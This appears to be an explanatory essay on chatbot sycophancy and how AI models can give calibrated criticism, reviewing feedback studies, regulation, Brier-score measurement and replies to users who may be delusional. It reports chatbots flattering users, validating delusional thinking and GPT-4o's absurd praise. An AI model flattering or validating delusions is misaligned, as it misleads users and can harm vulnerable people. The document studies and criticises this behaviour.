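Competition is more likely to correct excessive restrictions than flattery. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models wide freedom, trusting that any that restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This is plausible because restrictions annoy people straight away. But flattery usually pleases people at first, and they may never find out that a more honest chatbot would have stopped them investing in a bad idea. Users did complain about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but mostly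 because its praise was so absurd.

Outside pressure has also grown. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) connects the new Spec's rule about objectivity with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. Lawsuits allege that chatbots validated delusional thinking and isolated people from support. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies and asked for stronger safeguards.

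Laws have mostly dealt with narrower dangers. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, but it does not require a chatbot to give an honest opinion of a business plan. Lawsuits also tend to follow severe and visible harm, so a company could reduce its legal risk by making its chatbot handle delusions well, even if the chatbot kept praising mediocre ideas.

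A law against flattery in general would be hard to enforce because a regulator would need an agreed way to measure it, and existing tests of sycophancy can contradict one another.

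## How can an AI criticise ideas without making people afraid to share them?

Even a chatbot that judged ideas perfectly would do little good if people stopped showing it their early ones. Diehl and Stroebe found that merely expecting an audience can make people hold ideas back. People seem to fear an AI's judgement less than a person's, but this could change if chatbots become blunter. Developers can choose when a chatbot criticises, how it words the criticism and how much control the user has, though each choice has drawbacks.

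### Generating first and judging later

The simplest option is for the chatbot to withhold its verdict until the user has listed her ideas, so that she can write down the strange ones before they are judged. *Timing Matters* (2025) recommends delaying other kinds of AI help too, because a complete solution from a model can narrow people's thinking to one approach. The model might first ask for rough notes, then offer fragments of ideas, and later help evaluate the ideas.

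In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), some teams could use an AI assistant for 15 minutes while they searched for ideas, and others could use it for the same length of time while they chose between ideas. There were about 30 teams in each group. Creativity ratings averaged 4.88 for teams with early access, 4.52 for teams with later access and 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams with later access asked the assistant almost as many questions as those with early access, but their gain over teams without AI could easily be due to chance. The assistant was apparently more useful while teams were looking for ideas. But the researchers varied when teams had access, not whether the assistant criticised their ideas, so the result doesn't show that late criticism is useless.

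Criticism can also come too late. *FeedQUAC* (2025) cites research in which designers who received short, frequent feedback as they worked improved their designs more than those who received it only at the end. These designers were refining a design rather than collecting possibilities, so a chatbot could avoid judging while the woman with the tool-lending app lists ten ways for neighbours to share tools, then criticise the one she picks before she pays anyone to build it. If it is unclear which stage she has reached, the chatbot can ask her.

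### Respecting the person while judging the idea

A chatbot can also give the same criticism in a kinder way. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a social media job. GPT-4 then criticised each letter harshly. For about half the writers, it added a short summary that presented the same faults as chances to improve. The researchers also told each writer that the letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5, choosing the score at random.

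Writers who saw the summary rated the feedback as more positive (4.74 out of 7, compared with 3.92 for those who didn't) and thought it fairer. The summary didn't significantly affect how much effort writers put into revising, but receiving the low score made them work harder.

Kindness made the criticism easier to accept, but there is no sign that it made people do more in response. Low scores made people work harder even though the scores had nothing to do with the quality of the letters. This is a problem for anyone designing an honest critic, because a chatbot that aimed only to increase effort would underrate everybody. The writers were also paid participants who had to lengthen their letters, so the experiment can't show whether harsh criticism would have made them give up.

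Gentle wording can also hide the verdict. In one of the researchers' examples, the criticism says that the applicant has fundamentally misunderstood the job, but the summary calls the letter "a promising foundation". Someone who read only the summary would underestimate the problem.

People also react to the feedback itself, not only to who gives it. In a field experiment with 90 students, Weidlich et al. (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI*, hid whether feedback came from a teacher, another student or a language model. Students rated the teachers' feedback as less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise because of it. They didn't know who had written it, so something in the comments must have put them off, though feedback that people dislike may still be the most accurate.

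### Pairing high standards with confidence

People often can't tell why someone is criticising them. A pupil whose essay comes back covered in corrections may not know whether her teacher wants her to improve or thinks she is stupid. "Wise" feedback tries to remove this doubt by telling her that the teacher has high standards and believes she can meet them.

In *The mentor's dilemma* (1999), Cohen, Steele and Ross gave Black and white undergraduates largely negative feedback on their essays from a white reviewer. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) reports that the wise message, which combined high standards with reassurance that the student could meet them, made Black students less inclined to suspect the reviewer of bias and more motivated, by their own account. It made no difference to white students. Putting praise before the criticism did not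 improve Black students' responses, and mentioning high standards without reassurance was not enough either.

Yeager and colleagues then tried the method in a school. Forty-four pupils aged 12 or 13 wrote about a personal hero, and their teachers criticised the drafts as usual. The researchers attached a handwritten note from the teacher to each essay. Half of the notes explained the comments with "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The others said only that the comments were meant as feedback.

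Among Black pupils, 64% of those who got the wise note revised their essays, compared with 27% of those who got the neutral note. For white pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group had only 11 pupils, so the difference among Black pupils is four children. In another experiment, the wise note also improved the quality of the final drafts.

The effect may depend on how much people already distrust the critic. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tested a similar message with 94 undergraduates and did not reproduce the earlier findings, but those students already trusted their instructors and university. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) piloted a course that teaches the method to teachers. The pilot began with 36 teachers and examined their confidence and understanding,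 but not their pupils' work.

No one has shown that wise feedback works when a chatbot gives it. If people already worry less about an AI's motives, the message has less worry to relieve. The message also has to be believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B or C, because a note expressing high expectations might have seemed insincere to a failing pupil. A chatbot that tells every stranger "I know you can do this" is flattering them, since it has no evidence. It could honestly explain why it is being strict, or point to something the user has done, such as fixing the budget in their last draft.

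### Hints and questions in place of verdicts

A critic can point to part of the work and leave the person to decide what, if anything, is wrong with it. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people had better ideas when the AI asked them questions, though it also gave them facts and analogies. *VizCrit* tests this kind of hint more directly, because it compared three kinds of feedback on the same task.

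Its 36 novice designers each improved a badly designed poster for a dance workshop. One group could read general advice about design. A second saw hints drawn on the poster, such as colours showing which pieces of text lined up. The third saw marks that identified specific faults and proposed fixes.

| Average result | General advice | Hints | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design faults left in the poster | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
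| Designers' own creativity score | 65 | 72 | 83 |
| Experts' creativity rating, out of 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Points gained on a test of design principles | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.04 |

Designers who received fixes left significantly fewer faults than those who received general advice, and felt significantly more creative. The experts, who were members of the research team, rated these designers' posters as less creative on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but the ratings don't support the designers' higher opinion of their own creativity. Test scores didn't differ significantly either, so the fixes did not clearly stop people from learning.

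The hints led to more independent thought. Designers acted immediately on 82% of the fixes they viewed and 42% of the hints. They reflected aloud on 15% of the fixes and 34% of the hints. Many people who saw hints noticed a large empty space on the poster and thought of something to put there, while nobody who saw fixes noticed it.

Hints require more work from the user, and several designers wanted a button that would solve the problem for them. Hints may also be too subtle when the stakes are high. If the woman with the app is about to spend her savings on a plan that can't make money, asking her "Have you thought about revenue?" is too weak a warning.

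### Showing trade-offs and arguing the other side

An AI can also present an idea's possible problems alongside possible remedies, so that a flaw becomes the next problem to solve instead of a reason to feel foolish. For example, if a *FlexMind* user proposes cleaning clothes with lemon spray to save water, the tool can show that the spray won't remove all the dirt, then list possible remedies, such as adding ultrasonic vibration. The user can ask for the drawbacks of each remedy and continue from there.

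Twenty design and engineering professionals spent half an hour on one problem with *FlexMind* and half an hour on another with ChatGPT, both using the same underlying model. Experts who didn't know which tool had been used rated the quality of the *FlexMind* ideas at 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.59 for the ChatGPT ideas. Participants looked for trade-offs an average of 5.6 times with *FlexMind* and 0.5 times with ChatGPT. They left 13% of their starting ideas undeveloped with *FlexMind*, compared with 49% with ChatGPT.

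But the tool also gave people 50 starting ideas, and they saw about 63 solutions in total, compared to 18 with ChatGPT. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing more solutions. Users also can't tell from a list of drawbacks whether to continue.

Han and Martelaro built a more combative AI critic in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students wrote a first draft and then reviewed it in one of three ways. One group worked without help. Another followed written guidance on thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The third received objections from an AI that spoke for those people in a deliberately adversarial tone.

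| Average per student, after the first draft | Own review | Written guidance | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |

Both kinds of criticism led students to edit significantly more of their ideas. For example, when the AI objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to a call centre. The students knew that an AI had generated the objections, but still took them seriously. This is some evidence that people won't dismiss a machine's criticism the way they dismissed Nemeth's devil's advocates.

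However, students with the written guidance added significantly fewer new ideas than those who reviewed their work alone. One said that wondering whether people would approve "brought all those ideas down", which closely resembles evaluation apprehension, although the judges were imaginary. The group with AI objections fell in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. A specific objection may discourage new ideas less than a general worry about disapproval, because the student can answer it, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

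Arguing both sides also risks false balance. If a theory is plainly wrong, a page in its favour and a page against it will make the question seem open. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read even a neutral reply as approval.

### Letting the user choose how severe to be

Criticism may feel less threatening when people can control it. In Han and Martelaro's experiment, one group of students could mark which decisions they considered settled and which they wanted the AI to attack before it gave a second round of objections. Fourteen of the 15 did so. This group reported slightly more confidence than students given written guidance, though the difference could be due to chance.

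*Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026) let 38 digital artists control other aspects of the feedback on their own unfinished illustrations. They could choose topics such as anatomy or colour, state their skill level, and ask for more creative or more technical comments. The feedback began with what worked, then covered faults and detailed steps for correcting them.

Twenty-five of the artists said in their written answers that the feedback was helpful, and one wrote about learning to improve rather than feeling "belittled". The three who explicitly called it unhelpful described themselves as advanced or professional, and found it too vague or basic. The lead researcher, a professional artist with a large online following, had recruited participants through his own network, so they may have been inclined to like the tool. The study didn't compare the tool with a harsher critic, so we can't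 tell whether the choice of settings made the artists feel safe.

Giving people control over criticism lets them protect the assumption that most needs testing. Eleven of Han and Martelaro's students moved existing ideas into the area that the AI was supposed to leave alone. Some of these ideas relied on AI or chatbots, and the students were confident that the benefits outweighed the risks. A sensible compromise would let users choose the timing, topic and tone of criticism, but not change the chatbot's estimate of whether the idea will work. The chatbot should also mention a serious danger even if the user asked about something else.

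### Which tests measured the work?

| Test | Who took part | How researchers assessed the work |
|---|---|---|
| *FlexMind* | 20 professionals | Outside experts rated the ideas without knowing which tool people had used |
| *VizCrit* | 36 novices | Members of the research team counted faults and rated creativity |
| Han and Martelaro | 45 students | Researchers counted changes but did not rate quality |
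| Rajabli and colleagues | 38 artists | They did not; the results are artists' opinions and records of use |

None of these tests directly measured whether criticism made people more reluctant to share their next idea, and the closest evidence is mixed. Designers in *VizCrit* asked for feedback about 13 times on average when it gave hints and 9 times when it gave fixes, but only about 4 times when it gave general advice, so specific criticism evidently didn't scare them away. But the students who worked through written guidance on conflict added fewer ideas.

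### How to measure calibrated critique

A friendly tone is no use if the judgement is wrong, so developers also need to test the judgement. One way is to have an assistant give each idea a percentage chance of success, then wait to see what happens. The mean squared error, also called the Brier score, is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better.

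Suppose 20 of 100 ideas succeed. An assistant that gives every idea a 90% chance has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 on each success and 0.9² = 0.81 on each failure. Its average error is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. An assistant that gives every idea a 20% chance averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

The 20% assistant is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 20% of the ideas it judges succeed. But it gives every idea the same forecast, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Developers must therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate good ideas from bad. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

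The table adds two assistants that can partly distinguish ideas that will succeed from those that won't. Both pick the same 20 ideas as promising, and 12 of those succeed, compared with 8 of the other 80.

| Forecasts | Mean squared error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every idea | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 20% for every idea | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% for the promising ideas, 75% for the rest | 0.48 | 0.75 |
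| 60% for the promising ideas, 10% for the rest | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The assistant that says 95% or 75% can tell better ideas from worse ones but flatters them all, so its estimates are useful for ranking ideas but not for deciding whether any of them is worth pursuing. The assistant in the last row gives criticism that is both calibrated and informative.

Outcomes are harder to collect than forecasts. If people abandon the ideas that an assistant criticises, nobody learns whether it was right. Researchers could use finished projects that the model can't have read about, or pay people to try a random selection of ideas regardless of the forecast. They also have to define success in advance. For a poem, they might have to predict the ratings of a panel of readers, which is a weaker standard.

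Researchers could test an AI's objections by planting known faults in sound plans, then counting how many of the faults the AI finds and how many of its other objections are mistaken. To test whether its criticism makes people afraid to share ideas, they could randomly assign users to different AI critics and count how many ideas, especially odd ones, each person shares over the following month. A slightly less accurate critic might do more good than a more accurate one if people shared twice as many ideas with it.

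### One weak idea, three replies

Suppose the woman with the tool-lending app plans to spend £15,000 of her savings building it. She expects people to pay about £5 to borrow a tool, and she will keep 10% of that. The plan is weak, but a different version might work. The table shows three replies she could receive.

| Part of the reply | Unconditional praise | Blunt dismissal | Calibrated critique |
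|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "What a brilliant idea! You see problems that other people miss." | "This is a bad idea." | "Most people rarely use their drills, so there is something worth sharing here." |
| Verdict | "It could change how whole cities live." | "Apps like this always fail." | "I'd put your chance of earning back the £15,000 within three years at about 5%, though that's a rough guess. I'm being strict because it's your savings." |
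| Main reason | "Tools are expensive, and people love meeting their neighbours." | "Nobody lends a saw to a stranger." | "You'd keep 50p a loan, so you'd need 30,000 loans to cover the cost of the app, before paying for insurance." |
| Way forward | "Your passion will carry you through." | "Spend your money on something else." | "A yearly membership fee might work better. I don't know what insurance would cost, so ask before anyone borrows a saw." |
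| Next step | "Start building today!" | None | "You could try it on your street with a shared spreadsheet first. Shall we check the costs, or think of other versions?" |

The opening praise is about her, and the chatbot could say it to anybody. The dismissal opens without giving her credit for a real observation. The calibrated reply opens by naming a strength specific to her idea.

Saying "always fail" is as careless as saying "change how whole cities live". The dismissal may be closer to the truth about her current plan, but it also rules out every version she hasn't thought of yet. Someone could later score the 5% forecast for accuracy. With the remark about savings, the chatbot explains why it is being strict, as wise feedback does, without claiming to know how capable she is.

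The main reasons given in the praise are true but one-sided. One neighbour willing to lend a saw would disprove the reason in the dismissal, and the woman who proposed the idea might then ignore the rest of it. She can check the reason in the calibrated response herself. If 500 households each borrowed six tools a year, the 3,000 annual loans would take ten years to cover the £15,000.

**Way forward.** Passion won't change the 50p. Telling her to spend the money elsewhere might save her £15,000, but it doesn't tell her which part of the plan was at fault. In the calibrated reply, the chatbot suggests a change to address the main weakness and admits what it doesn't know.

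The praise encourages her to take the most expensive step next. The dismissal ends the conversation, and she may not bring her next idea to the chatbot. The calibrated reply suggests a cheap test and lets her choose between judging this version of her idea and coming up with others.

The calibrated reply is longer and less exciting than the praise, and it might reasonably disappoint her. It could also be wrong. However politely the chatbot expressed it, the 5% figure would be a mistake if similar schemes usually earn back their costs.

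### Would people leave for a flattering assistant?

Honest criticism from an AI can't help users who leave for a chatbot that flatters them. This objection is serious because Cheng's participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot than to a critical one.

Some of the newer tests suggest that people can enjoy criticism when it helps them do something. The professionals enjoyed using *FlexMind*, which constantly pointed out drawbacks, more than ChatGPT. Han and Martelaro's students rated their adversarial AI an average of 5.13 out of 7 for enjoyment. One student skipped over the aggressive tone and focused on the information, but another felt discouraged because the AI had criticised "every aspect I think of".

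These people used the tools for a single paid session and could not switch to a flattering assistant. A better test would give them both kinds of assistant for several weeks and record which one they opened when they had a new idea. Researchers would also have to follow the people who left. If those most attached to their ideas left first, the remaining users would look satisfied, while the people who most needed criticism would get none.

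A developer can reduce the risk of making people afraid to share ideas by having the assistant match its criticism to the stakes. Someone who shares a birthday poem for her sister probably doesn't need a list of its faults, but someone about to remortgage her house needs to know the faults in her plan. Published calibration scores might also help, because people could see which assistants' praise is reliable. Some people would still prefer an assistant that flatters them, and wording the criticism better is unlikely to change that.

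### When the user may be unwell

Most of these methods assume that the user can weigh evidence. Someone in a psychotic episode may not be able to, so the same methods could harm them. If the chatbot argued both sides, it would be making a case for the delusion as well as against it. Detailed questions about a secret discovery would invite the person to develop it further. A forecast of "about 1%" might sound like a good reason to keep going to someone who believes that success would save the world. A person who could choose which ideas to protect from criticism would probably protect the delusion.

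Debate has a similar problem, because each rebuttal gives the person something new to explain away. A long argument can also keep them from sleeping. It is probably better for the chatbot to say once, clearly and kindly, that it doesn't share the belief, then stop discussing the theory and turn to how the person is feeling, whether they are safe, and who could be with them. OpenAI's example reply to the man who thought aircraft were stealing his thoughts roughly follows this pattern. But the evidence for this approach is limited, because researchers have mostly tested such replies on written scenarios and simulated users.

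Some people who seem deluded do respond to evidence. Allan Brooks gave up his theory after comparing two chatbots' responses to it, so a rule against discussing the evidence could have left him worse off. A chatbot can't diagnose anyone, but it can ask what result would make the person abandon the idea. A healthy enthusiast can usually name one and is unlikely to find the question insulting. If the person says nothing would, or that every objection is part of a plot, more arguments are unlikely to help. Someone who hasn't slept for three nights and plans to stop taking their medication needs help with sleep and medication first, even if the theory later turns out to be sound.
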